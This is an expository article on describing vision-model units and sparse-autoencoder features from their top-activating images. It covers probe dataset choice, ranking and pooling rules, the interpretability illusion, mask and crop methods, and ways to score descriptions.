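# Describing vision neurons by captioning the images that activate them most

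## What a description of a vision unit is and how it is made

Neuron description is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. It describes one component of an image model in a few words of plain language, such as "dog faces" or "blue lines". Researchers usually run a large collection of images through the model, pick out those that the component responds to most strongly, and describe what they have in common. People used to write these descriptions, but other models now write most of them.

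Describing a unit can take more than naming one object. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) found a neuron in a network trained to classify scenes that activates on patches of grass only when animals are nearby. A good description of this neuron needs to say that the grass is near animals.

### Units and activation maps

An image model is a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers in the layer below. A unit is a component of a layer that produces a single number, called its activation, for each location in an image.

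In a convolutional network, a unit is a channel. The network slides a small filter across the output of the previous layer and records how strongly the filter responds at each position. This grid of responses is the unit's activation map, and its high values show where in the image the unit fired. The maps get coarser in deeper layers. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network whose first layer had 96 units with 55-by-55 maps and whose fifth layer had 256 units with 13-by-13 maps. Each cell of a late map therefore depends on a sizeable patch of the image, called the unit's receptive field.

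A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch through its layers. A unit is one entry in that list, and its values across the patches form a map. Many transformers also carry a class token, an extra list that isn't tied to any patch and gathers information about the whole image. A unit in the class token has one value per image, so it has no map.

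Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, mention one in the network Inception v1 that reacts to cat faces and also to the fronts of cars. A common explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, and so store them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to pull these apart. Given the list of activations e at one patch, it computes a much longer code z and then rebuilds e from it:

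z = σ(W_enc (e − b_pre) + b_enc),  ê = W_dec z + b_pre

The W's and b's are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Training pushes ê towards e while keeping nearly all entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is an SAE feature. It has a value at every patch, so it has an activation map and counts as a unit. Zhang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2¹⁷ (131,072) features on one layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that takes images and text, and allowed at most 256 features to be active at once. That is too many features for people to describe by looking at the images for each one, which is much of the reason for automating the work.

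It is still unclear whether SAE features are cleaner than neurons. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) call the results so far inconclusive. They also found that the established measures of SAE interpretability don't correlate with one another or with the researchers' own score, which tests how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from an explanation of it.

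Transformer activation maps need careful reading because attention lets every patch draw on every other, so a unit can fire at one patch because of something in another. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe an SAE feature they named "Despair", whose highest activation fell on a patch of background floor. When they traced the activation back to the input, they found that the evidence behind it was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. A description based only on the highlighted patch would miss the pills. They checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand and found this mismatch most often at layer 22, where it affected about 14% of them, though the count was subjective and covered only one model.

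### From a probe dataset to an exemplar set

The images that researchers run through the model make up the probe dataset. What they want from it is the set of inputs that activate the unit. Hernandez and colleagues define this exemplar set as

Eᵢ = {x ∈ X : fᵢ(x) > ηᵢ}

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on input x, and ηᵢ is a threshold chosen for that unit. For a convolutional unit, X contains every possible image patch the size of the unit's receptive field.

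Nobody can compute this set, because even a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in 8-bit colour can take about 10⁸⁷⁴ different forms, nearly all of them noise. Researchers therefore use a probe dataset in place of X, and the k images with the highest activations in place of all images above the threshold. Hernandez and colleagues used k = 15, Zhang and colleagues used 5, and Zhou and colleagues used 60. Ranking images requires one number per image, so researchers first pool each map, commonly by taking its mean or maximum. They then apply the threshold only within each chosen image, to mark the region where the unit fired, called the activation mask.

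The set in the definition depends on the unit and its threshold, but the top 15 images also depend on the probe dataset. If a unit fires on something absent from the dataset, it will still have 15 top images, but none of them will show it.

The set also contains only hits. Fifteen patches of grass beside cows and dogs fit "grass" just as well as they fit "grass near animals". What separates the two readings is the empty lawn on which the unit did not fire, and the empty lawn is not in the set. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, offer a measure of how much such missing images are worth. They gave a vision-language model (GPT-5.6-Terra) two photographs that it had not seen and asked which one activates a given SAE feature more, so that guessing scores 50%. For features of the image encoder DINOv3 on a dataset of bird photographs:

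| Evidence given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A text description, written from the top images | 62.8% |
| The top images themselves | 66.3% |
| The top images and some low-activation images | 73.0% |

On ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, the description did almost as well as the top images (74.1% against 74.7%). Descriptions seem to fall furthest behind the images when the categories are similar, such as species of birds.

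### Reading by eye, then labels from a fixed list

The earliest descriptions came from people. Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers the 60 images that most activated a unit, each cut down to the region where the unit fired. Workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups ranging from simple colours and elements to whole scenes. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. This method gives rich descriptions, but a person has to examine every unit.

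Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, removed the person. They assembled Broden, a dataset in which human labels mark the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials and colours, with textures and scenes labelled for the image as a whole. They then treated each unit as if it were an attempt to find one of those concepts. The method scales the activation map up to the size of the image, keeps the region above a high threshold, and compares it with the labelled region for every concept on the list. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

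IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Suppose a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, the labelled grass covers 300, and 60 pixels lie in both. The IoU is 60 / 340, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues sum the intersections and unions separately over the dataset before dividing. The unit receives the label with the highest score, and counts as a detector for it if the score exceeds 0.04.

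A unit can be a useful detector even if its IoU is low. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, report a unit whose IoU with airplanes was only 9.0%. Checking whether its peak activation passed a cut-off distinguished airplane images from other ImageNet images with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

Network Dissection also gave a reason to study single units. The 2017 study rotated the activations of one layer at random, which preserves the information in them, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So individual units line up with human concepts more than random directions do, at least in that network. If random mixtures of units were just as easy to label, describing one unit would reveal little about how the network organises its work.

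A unit that responds to something missing from Broden's list of concepts gets a poor score or a wrong label, however clear its behaviour. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels from the list in the fifth layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the list had too few words for simple colours and textures. A list of single concepts also cannot express "grass near animals". The best available label is probably "grass", which wrongly implies that the unit responds to grass with no animals nearby.

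### What free text adds, and how a description comes about

A sentence can describe a relation ("two of the same object next to each other"), a part ("upper portion of animal legs") or a colour combined with a kind of thing ("bright red and yellow objects"). People wrote these descriptions for Hernandez and colleagues. When the researchers deleted neurons from an image classifier, accuracy fell faster if they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than if they deleted neurons at random.

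Producing such a sentence takes four steps. The first is to choose the images, which requires a probe dataset, a way of ranking its images, and the number k of top-ranked images to keep. The second is to mark the region that matters in each image. This step is delicate for the grass unit, because a mask drawn tightly around the grass may cut out the animals. The third is to write the description, and the fourth is to check it, preferably against images not used to write it.

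The methods differ most in the writing, and there are three main ways to do it.

- Hernandez and colleagues train a captioner, a model that takes images and writes a sentence about them, on descriptions that people gave for the top images of some 20,000 units. Their system, MILAN, then searches for the sentence whose probability the images raise the most.
- Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, train nothing, and have an existing captioner write a separate sentence for each image. A language model then reads those sentences, without the images, and summarises what they share; the whole pipeline goes by the name Describe-and-Dissect.
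- Zhang and colleagues show all the top images at once to a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. The same model does the looking and the comparing, and it may reply that it can find no common pattern.

### Scoring a sentence

Free-text descriptions are harder to check. An IoU is computed by counting pixels, but two good descriptions of the same unit may not share a word. For one unit in Hernandez and colleagues' data, one person wrote "long, thin objects" and another wrote "brown snakes". Papers throughout this literature use two automatic measures of similarity between descriptions.

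*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares a candidate text with a reference text. It uses a language model to turn each word or word piece into a vector that reflects its context. It then matches each piece of the reference to the most similar piece of the candidate, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages these cosines to get recall R. Matching in the other direction gives precision P, and the score is F = 2PR / (P + R).

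Unrelated sentences score well above zero on this measure, so the paper suggests rescaling each score to (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average for randomly paired sentences. If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.83 would become 0.15. Published figures almost certainly look so different because some are rescaled and others are not. Hernandez and colleagues report scores between 0.31 and 0.38 for MILAN on networks held out from its training, while Bai and colleagues, using a different test, report 0.82 for MILAN and 0.83 for their own method. Bai and colleagues' scores look unrescaled, so the 0.01 gap between them may be larger than it seems.

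CLIP can compare a text with an image directly. It is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web so that a picture and its caption receive vectors pointing in similar directions. CLIP similarity is the cosine between two such vectors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, observed values from roughly 0 to 0.4 between images and captions, so 0.3 is a high score. Zhang and colleagues' descriptions averaged 23.6 (apparently the cosine times 100) against the images they described and 18.2 against random images, so most of the score was present even when the image was unrelated to the description. CLIP can also compare two texts, and those values tend to be higher. Bai and colleagues report 0.76 between their descriptions and the correct class names.

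### What a unit responds to and what it does

A description made this way summarises inputs that activate the unit strongly, but it does not show what the rest of the network does with the activation. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the image regions "do not completely characterize the neuron's function in the broader network". The grass unit might help the network recognise pastures, count as evidence against indoor scenes, or have no effect on any decision. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the same objection to Network Dissection, which does not show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept in its label.

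Testing whether a unit's label matches its role in the network requires an intervention. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues forced chosen units in a scene classifier to output zero. Removing the four units that mattered most for "ski resort" cut accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Those four had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree, so in this case the labels match the role.

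A concept can be common among a layer's descriptions without mattering to the network's accuracy. Bai and colleagues described the units in a late layer of a network that classifies satellite images by land cover. The most common concept was "fishing", assigned to 41.65% of the units. Deleting those units left accuracy at 95.26%, with no change in any of the ten classes. Deleting the 29.74% described as pink or purple reduced it to 24.33%, with six classes at zero. The probe dataset mixed satellite images with ordinary photographs. Probably the "fishing" units were described from the photographs and hardly fired on the satellite images.

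## Choosing the probe images and the top-activating examples

Researchers have to choose a probe dataset, a rule for ranking its images, how many of the top images to keep, and whether to discard any of them. Papers tend to cover these choices in a few lines. Bai and colleagues concede that methods differ in them "with little to no justification", and that the differences change which images rank highest.

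The table compares the choices in four papers. The last row comes from *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which describes neurons in LLaVA 1.5.

| Work | Probe images | Ranked by | Top images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (MILAN) | ImageNet or Places365, to match the network | Maximum of the map | 15 |
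| Bai and colleagues (Describe-and-Dissect) | ImageNet validation set plus Broden, with added crops | Mean of the map | 10 in their rating study |
| Zhang and colleagues | 46,684 images, partly from the model's own training data | Mean over 576 patches | 5 |
| Xu and colleagues | 23,000 COCO photographs with text | Highest activation | 50, of which the describer sees 5 |

Five images out of 46,684 are the top 0.01% of a probe dataset, and 50 out of 23,000 are the top 0.2%. The fraction of images counted as "top-activating" therefore varies about twentyfold even among these four.

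### Which images to run through the model

The probe dataset can change a unit's label completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a scene classifier, first with ADE20k (19,733 images) and then with Pascal (10,103 images). Sixty of the units got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" on ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.069, and "horse" on Pascal, with 0.171. Another went from "tent" (0.042) to "bus" (0.279). All four scores clear the 0.04 threshold for calling a unit a detector, so a researcher with only one of the datasets couldn't have told from the score that the other would give a different label.

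Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up each label's score on the other dataset and found that it was usually below 0.04, which suggests that most of these units don't respond to both things. They suspect that the labels differ because the datasets' contents differ. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Network Dissection also takes its vocabulary from the probe dataset, so swapping datasets changes the available words as well as the images. Free-text descriptions aren't limited to the dataset's vocabulary, but they still depend on its images.

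Their advice is to use probe images that resemble the model's training data. Bai and colleagues instead defend using synthetic images, arguing that an explanation should hold for all inputs, so a unit labelled "car" should fire on every kind of car. The better choice probably depends on the question. Images like the training data show what the unit does in normal use, but they will miss its responses to anything unusual. A broad collection can reveal those responses, but the resulting description may be based on images that the model never receives in use.

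Bai and colleagues also ran their method with CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, as the probe dataset, and report that it still performed well. Many of the resulting descriptions in the early layers name colours, such as "blue-themed scenes" and "green-themed imagery". These descriptions may be correct for early layers, but they are weaker evidence than showing that the same unit keeps its description when the images change.

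Someone who controls the probe dataset can choose a neuron's description. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) changed MILAN's description of one unit from buses to beds by altering 800 of the 36,500 images in the Places365 validation set. Making the same switch with Network Dissection required altering 2,532 of the 63,296 images in Broden. This wouldn't happen by accident, but it is a concern for anyone who audits a model with images supplied by its developer.

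### The interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about relying on top examples comes from research on language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a clear concept that doesn't fit the other two sets.

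Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the top sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. So finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron is meaningful. But in the image network that Bau and colleagues studied, random rotation removed most of the concepts. The illusion may be weaker in vision, or matching pixels to a labelled region may be a stricter test than asking people whether ten sentences have something in common.

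Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations, though they also allow for some annotator error. Sentences from the four datasets occupy separate regions of the activation space, and a simple classifier can tell the datasets apart. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things. The top sentences from any one dataset come from the part of its region furthest along the neuron's direction. They share a topic because they are neighbours, and would do so even if the neuron had nothing to do with that topic.

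*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the result instead to "subtle polysemanticity", meaning that the neuron really responds to several things. If so, all three readings of neuron 221 could be partly right, whereas under the geometric explanation they could all be wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which is sensible under either explanation.

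Mixing the datasets is a different remedy, and probably a worse one. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies partly on it, arguing that consistent behaviour is more meaningful when the corpus is diverse. As evidence, it reports that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of the corpus. This is worth checking for each unit, because it often isn't true. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped only 38% of the time. Where they don't overlap, the top ten of the merged dataset all come from one source, and the pattern in the other source is missed. Ranking the images separately within each source avoids this and adds almost no work.

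The unit labelled both "pool table" and "horse" seems to show the same effect in an image network, although its labels came from a fixed list. Recent vision research has approached the problem more with statistics than by swapping datasets.

### How large the probe dataset needs to be

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the probe dataset as a random sample from a larger population of images. The score of a label on the sample is then an estimate of its score on the population, and they work out how far off it can be. One possible score is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree (both present or both absent). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error for a single concept is at most

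r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of probe images. Another score is AUROC, the chance that an image showing the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. Its bound is

r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

where ρ is the share of probe images that show the concept. Suppose we want an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. Accuracy needs about 740 images. AUROC needs about 15,500 if the concept appears in 5% of them, and about 740,000 if it appears in 0.1%.

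These are worst-case guarantees, and smaller samples are often enough. High accuracy is weak evidence that a unit detects a rare concept, because a unit that fires on 5% of images will agree 95% of the time with a concept that never appears.

Choosing the best label from a list requires more images, because any label's score might be an overestimate. With 1,000 candidates, the number of images needed almost triples. The theorem assumes a finite list, so it doesn't directly cover free-text descriptions. But rare concepts are a problem for those too, because a concept that appears in 0.1% of images will appear in only about 23 of 23,000.

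Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the probe dataset many times, label the unit on each new sample, and return a set of labels with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. This should catch a label that depends on a handful of images, but not a problem like the pool table and the horse, because resampling ADE20k doesn't add any images from Pascal.

The benefit of adding probe images seems to level off fairly early. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model describe each SAE feature from its five top-activating images, and varied the size of the probe dataset. The descriptions kept improving on all their measures as the dataset grew, but the gains shrank beyond about 15,000 images. These results are averages over features, and features that respond to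 something rare may well keep benefiting for longer.

The main reason to stop adding images is the computation they require. Zhang and colleagues used a subset of 46,684 images, which amount to 27 million patches, because their computing resources were limited. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why getting examples from images takes more computation than getting them from text. Each image gives 256 tokens in Gemma-3-4B, but most images are too simple for every token to activate different features. In a bad case, a whole image may be no more informative than a single text token. The researchers give this as a primary reason for not having analysed all of the model's features.

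### Turning a map into one number

The two usual rules, maximum and mean, can disagree completely. Take two images with 7-by-7 maps:

| | Activation map | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | One cell at 10, the other 48 at 0 | 10 | 10/49 ≈ 0.20 |
| Image B | All 49 cells at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Ranking by maximum activation puts image A first, while ranking by mean activation puts image B first, with more than seven times A's score. Suppose A shows a kitchen with a dog's face in one corner, and B is a close-up of a shaggy rug. If the rest of the probe dataset follows the same pattern, the captioner gets pictures with dogs when images are ranked by maximum and pictures of rugs when they are ranked by mean. The unit could then get two unrelated descriptions even if the captioner describes both sets perfectly.

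The difference is larger on finer grids. Zhang and colleagues average over 576 patches, so an image with one patch at 10 and the rest at 0 has a mean of only 0.017. It would rank below an image with a weak activation of 0.02 on every patch.

The mean works well for textures, scenes and large objects, where the response is spread out. It also prevents a single stray value from ranking an image first. Such values are a concern in transformers, as with the "Despair" feature that peaked on a patch of bare floor. However, the mean favors large objects over small ones. A unit that detects something small may get a vague description such as "indoor scenes", because the images with the highest mean have weak activation all over.

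The maximum finds small parts wherever they occur but works less well for textures. A texture unit may get images in which only one spot matches the texture very well, and the description may then name whatever object is at that spot. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the mean is the typical choice for SAE features in vision models.

The rule for ranking images also affects comparisons between methods. Bai and colleagues asked people to rate descriptions against the ten images with the highest mean activation. They acknowledge that images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better, because its training descriptions came from images ranked that way. On one network, descriptions from their own method averaged 4.15 out of 5 and MILAN's averaged 3.21. Some of that gap may come from the ranking rule.

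Bai and colleagues reduce the problem by adding crops of strongly activated regions to the probe dataset, so that the dog's face can fill its own image and have a high mean activation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids pooling by ranking single patches. It keeps the top 50 for each SAE feature and saves each patch with the full image it came from. But several neighbouring patches of the same aircraft can make the top 50, so the 50 patches may come from far fewer than 50 images.

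Ranking the images both ways is a useful check that takes little extra computation, since the maps already exist. If the two lists look alike, the choice of rule doesn't matter for that unit. Otherwise, the description should at least state which rule selected the images.

### How many images to keep

The top five images take less computation to process than the top fifteen and activate the unit most strongly, but all five can share something irrelevant. Suppose 80% of the images that strongly activate a unit for branches also contain a bird. If the top images were a random draw from these, all five would contain a bird 33% of the time (0.8⁵), compared with 3.5% of the time for all fifteen (0.8¹⁵).

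Ferrando and colleagues found mistakes of this kind. For one SAE feature, the description based on the top five images was a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. They compared it with a description made by steering, which uses no exemplars. They gave the model a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the encoder's activations, and prompted the model to describe the image. The resulting description was a dense cluster of thin branches and small dark berries.

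They then examined the 300 features on which steering most outperformed the top images, as measured by the overlap between the described region and the feature's active region. Steering never described these features as animals, whereas the top images led to animal descriptions for 125 of the 300 in each of the two models tested when the whole image stayed visible under a heatmap, and for far fewer when they blacked out the inactive patches. They picked these features because the two methods disagreed, so the figures don't show how common the error is overall. More exemplars might not fix the error, because about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals. With ImageNet as the probe dataset, images of branches will often include birds, however many images one keeps.

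Keeping more images also causes a problem when the concept is rare. If only 23 images in the probe dataset show it, the top 50 must include at least 27 that don't. A describer told to find what all 50 share would have to give a generic description.

Xu and colleagues compromise by spreading their choices out. They keep the top 50 samples to decide whether a neuron responds to images, text or both. To GPT-4o, the model that writes the description, they show only those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. They also tested how much the ranking helps, by writing descriptions from five samples drawn at random from all 23,000. To score a description, they used it to predict the neuron's activations on other samples and computed the correlation with the real ones:

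| Neurons responding to | Described from top samples | Described from random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

For neurons that respond to images, top samples helped surprisingly little, even though the test samples also came from the top 20. One possible reason is that the images given to GPT-4o had the activated patches highlighted, so even a random image contained some information about the neuron. The measure may also be too crude to detect the difference, and a correlation of 0.16 is low in any case.

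There is a case for adding images from lower in the ranking to the top ones, though random images aren't a good substitute for the top ones. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs, low-activation images improved a model's predictions. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, also point out that checking a description only against top images ignores how the unit behaves at lower activations. Bai and colleagues regard this as a weakness of all existing methods and know of no good solution. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) offers at least a partial one. It divides a unit's activations into several ranges and explains each separately, but its explanations are logical combinations of listed concepts rather than free text.

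### Filtering exemplars by how well they fit a segment

Some researchers don't simply take the strongest images. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, also consider the shape of the active region. They divide each image into segments by grouping patches that lie close together and attend strongly to each other inside the model. They then compare the set M of patches where an SAE feature is active with every segment C_g, and rank the images by

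Ψ = z̄ × IoU,  where IoU = max_g |M ∩ C_g| / |M ∪ C_g|

Here z̄ is the feature's mean activation on the image. An image with a mean of 2.0 and a best IoU of 0.3 scores 0.6. An image with a mean of 1.0 but a best IoU of 0.8 scores 0.8 and ranks higher.

Liao and colleagues illustrate the rule with a feature for rice. In one image, the active region closely matches a segment of rice. In a second, it also covers part of a table. In a third, it falls on the background of a shelf that is similar in colour to rice. Activation rises from the first image to the third while the IoU falls, so ranking by activation alone would put the shelf first. They consider the shelf a spurious activation and say that the rule suppresses "polysemantic noise" of this sort. They add that the segments come from the model's own attention, and so reflect how the model divides up the image. They also argue that a vision-language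 model can describe a complete object more easily than scattered fragments.

The practical argument seems right, but the rule also discards evidence that a feature is mixed. The feature fired most strongly on the shelf image. It may respond to both rice and some shelves, or to a pale, grainy colour, with no special connection to rice. Either way, "rice" would be a misleading description, and the rule has removed the image that could have corrected it. So a tidy description obtained with Ψ can't count as evidence that the feature stands for one thing.

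The rule also doesn't reliably remove mixing. It penalises a feature for being active in several segments of the same image, but a feature that covers a whole cat in one image and a whole car in another gets a high IoU in both.

Ψ is also low when a neuron responds to only a small part of an object. In the earlier example, suppose the dog in image A fills a segment of nine cells. The single active cell has an IoU of 1/9, and if z̄ is the mean over the whole map, Ψ is about 0.02. In image B, all 49 cells are active, and if the largest segment has 30 cells, the IoU is 30/49 and Ψ is about 0.92. B's score is about 40 times A's, up from seven times.

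Liao and colleagues also use these segments to train their sparse autoencoder, penalising it when a feature is active across several segments. So the filter probably removes fewer images for their features than it would for ordinary neurons. Anyone applying it elsewhere could report how many of the strongest images it removed, because if it removed most of them, the description covers only part of what the unit does.

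### Units that may never fire

All these rules return a set of top images for every unit, including units that don't respond to anything. This may explain the "fishing" units that Bai and colleagues found in their satellite-image classifier. About 853 of the 2,048 units in layer 4 were "fishing" units, and deleting them all didn't change the accuracy for any class. These figures support Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the units are irrelevant to the task, but they don't show that the units have anything to do with fishing.

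It seems likely that many of the more than 800 "fishing" units in the land-cover classifier never fire at all. Their activation would then be zero on every image, and deleting them would change nothing. All the probe images would tie for first place, so the "top" images would be whichever ones the sorting routine returned. If it returned the same ones each time, hundreds of inactive units would get the same description. The units might instead respond to fishing in the ordinary photographs of the probe dataset, which came from ImageNet and Broden, and not activate on satellite images, but it would be strange for a land-cover classifier to have so many units like that.

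The word may come from the first class in ImageNet's usual order, the tench, a freshwater fish. Many of the tench photographs show an angler holding one, and a routine that breaks ties by position could have picked them, depending on how the datasets were joined. This whole explanation is an inference from the accuracy figures, not something Bai and colleagues report.

This would be easy to test by looking at the highest activation of each "fishing" unit, or by shuffling the probe images and ranking them again. A unit that responds to something would keep its top images after the shuffle, while a silent one would probably get new ones. Ranking the satellite images separately would also show which units are active in the classifier's normal use.

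Withholding a description from a unit that never fires makes sense, but filtering out weak units calls for more caution. Xu and colleagues identified neurons that responded only weakly to both images and text, even on their top samples. Deleting the 14.6% of neurons that best fitted this pattern cut LLaVA's accuracy at answering questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%, so the model was still using them. Deleting the same number at random cut accuracy further, to 54.3%, so the weak neurons mattered less than average.

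## Marking the active region with masks, crops and heatmaps

Many units respond to only a small part of each of their top images. A captioner given the whole image can't tell which part, so it describes whatever stands out. If a unit for wicker fires on a basket in the corner of a kitchen, the caption will probably mention the kitchen or the person cooking in it. Captioners learn to do this from their training data. Hernandez and colleagues note in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* that the standard captioning datasets focus on the overall scene in a single image.

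Bai and colleagues say that captioners are more likely to pick up irrelevant objects than methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts. When they ran their own method on whole images only, some descriptions included things that had little to do with the unit. They give examples but no ratings, so it's hard to say how often this happens.

Researchers can mark the active region with a binary mask, black out everything else, crop the image to that region, or lay a heatmap over the intact picture. Removing the surroundings stops a captioner from describing them, but it can make what remains impossible to recognise.

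### Masks from a percentile

Hernandez and colleagues set each unit's threshold at the 99th percentile of its activations, and the mask covers the cells above it. If the probe dataset has 50,000 images and the unit has 7-by-7 maps, there are 2.45 million activations, and the masks keep the top 24,500. That averages about one cell for every two images, but the high values cluster in the top images, so the masks there can be much larger.

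The threshold adapts to the scale of each unit's activations, and an image in which the unit fires weakly gets a small mask or none. But a 1% threshold suits some units better than others. If a unit that responds to sky is active in 10% of all cells, the masks cover only the tenth of those cells where it is most active.

Rare features have the opposite problem. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Zhang and colleagues trained allows at most 256 of its 131,072 features to be active on each patch, so the average feature is active on at most 0.2% of patches. The 99th percentile of that feature's activations is therefore zero, and the mask would include every patch where the feature is active. Liao and colleagues use the same rule for their own SAE features, keeping every patch with positive activation. Such a mask gives a barely active patch the same weight as the strongest one.

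MILAN's captioner uses the mask to weight the image features it reads, so that it gives "most (but not exclusive) attention" to the active region. Those features come from an encoder that has already processed the whole image, so even the ones inside the mask carry some information about the surroundings. This context helps the captioner describe a unit that responds to grass near animals. It may also explain a known failure of MILAN, in which the caption describes the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

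### Blacking out everything else

Zhang and colleagues black out all but the most activated patches of each image before giving it to a vision-language model, so the model can't describe the background.

A captioning model may be unable to describe the active region when the rest of the image is blacked out. Liao and colleagues use images with 576 patches, so a single visible patch is 0.17% of the picture. They warn that active regions can be small, incomplete, scattered or mixed with background. In one of their examples, the ordinary SAE feature that best matched a hat also covered patches of the wearer's black suit. Masking everything else would leave a hat and some dark fragments, without the person wearing them. Another feature, for glasses on a table, missed a glass on a table further away.

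Zhang and colleagues measured how well the active region matches what the description names. They used a segmentation model to outline the named thing in each image, then computed the IoU between the outlined area and the active region. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. It was highest for materials (0.39) and lowest for colours (0.10). If the two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.20 means that they share only a third of their area. Zhang and colleagues found that a description could still be accurate when the IoU was low. But with an average of 0.20, a black mask probably often shows part of an object, or an object together with something else.

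Liao and colleagues widen the mask by one patch at its edges to give their vision-language model some context around the active region. If diagonal neighbours count, a single patch becomes a 3-by-3 block with nine times the area, while a 10-by-10 block becomes 12 by 12 and grows by only 44%. The smallest regions, which are the hardest to recognise, therefore gain the most relative to their size. However, one extra patch won't show a cow standing three patches away from the grass. Liao and colleagues' main experiments don't compare descriptions with and without the widening, so its benefit is plausible but untested.

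### Cropping with Otsu's method

Cropping turns the active region into a separate image. Bai and colleagues do this in three steps. They call the procedure attention cropping, although it uses the unit's activation map rather than a transformer's attention.

**Find a threshold.** Otsu's method, a standard technique for separating light and dark parts of a picture, divides the map into a background and a foreground. It tries different thresholds λ and keeps the one that maximises the between-class variance:

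σ_B² = W_b W_f (μ_b − μ_f)²

W_b and W_f are the fractions of the map below and above λ, and μ_b and μ_f are the mean activations of those two parts. The variance is large when the two means are far apart and neither part is tiny. Take this 4-by-4 map:

```
9  9  2  0
9  2  0  0
2  2  0  2
0  0  2  9
```

Only two thresholds make a difference, one between 0 and 2 and one between 2 and 9:

| Threshold | W_b | W_f | μ_b | μ_f | σ_B² |
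|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Between 2 and 9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

The higher threshold wins, so the foreground consists of the four cells with a value of 9.

An image-processing routine traces the contour of each foreground region and draws a rectangular box around it. The three cells in the top left form an L, so their 2-by-2 box also includes a cell with a value of only 2. The cell in the bottom right gets its own box. On an image 224 pixels wide, the crops are 112 and 56 pixels wide.

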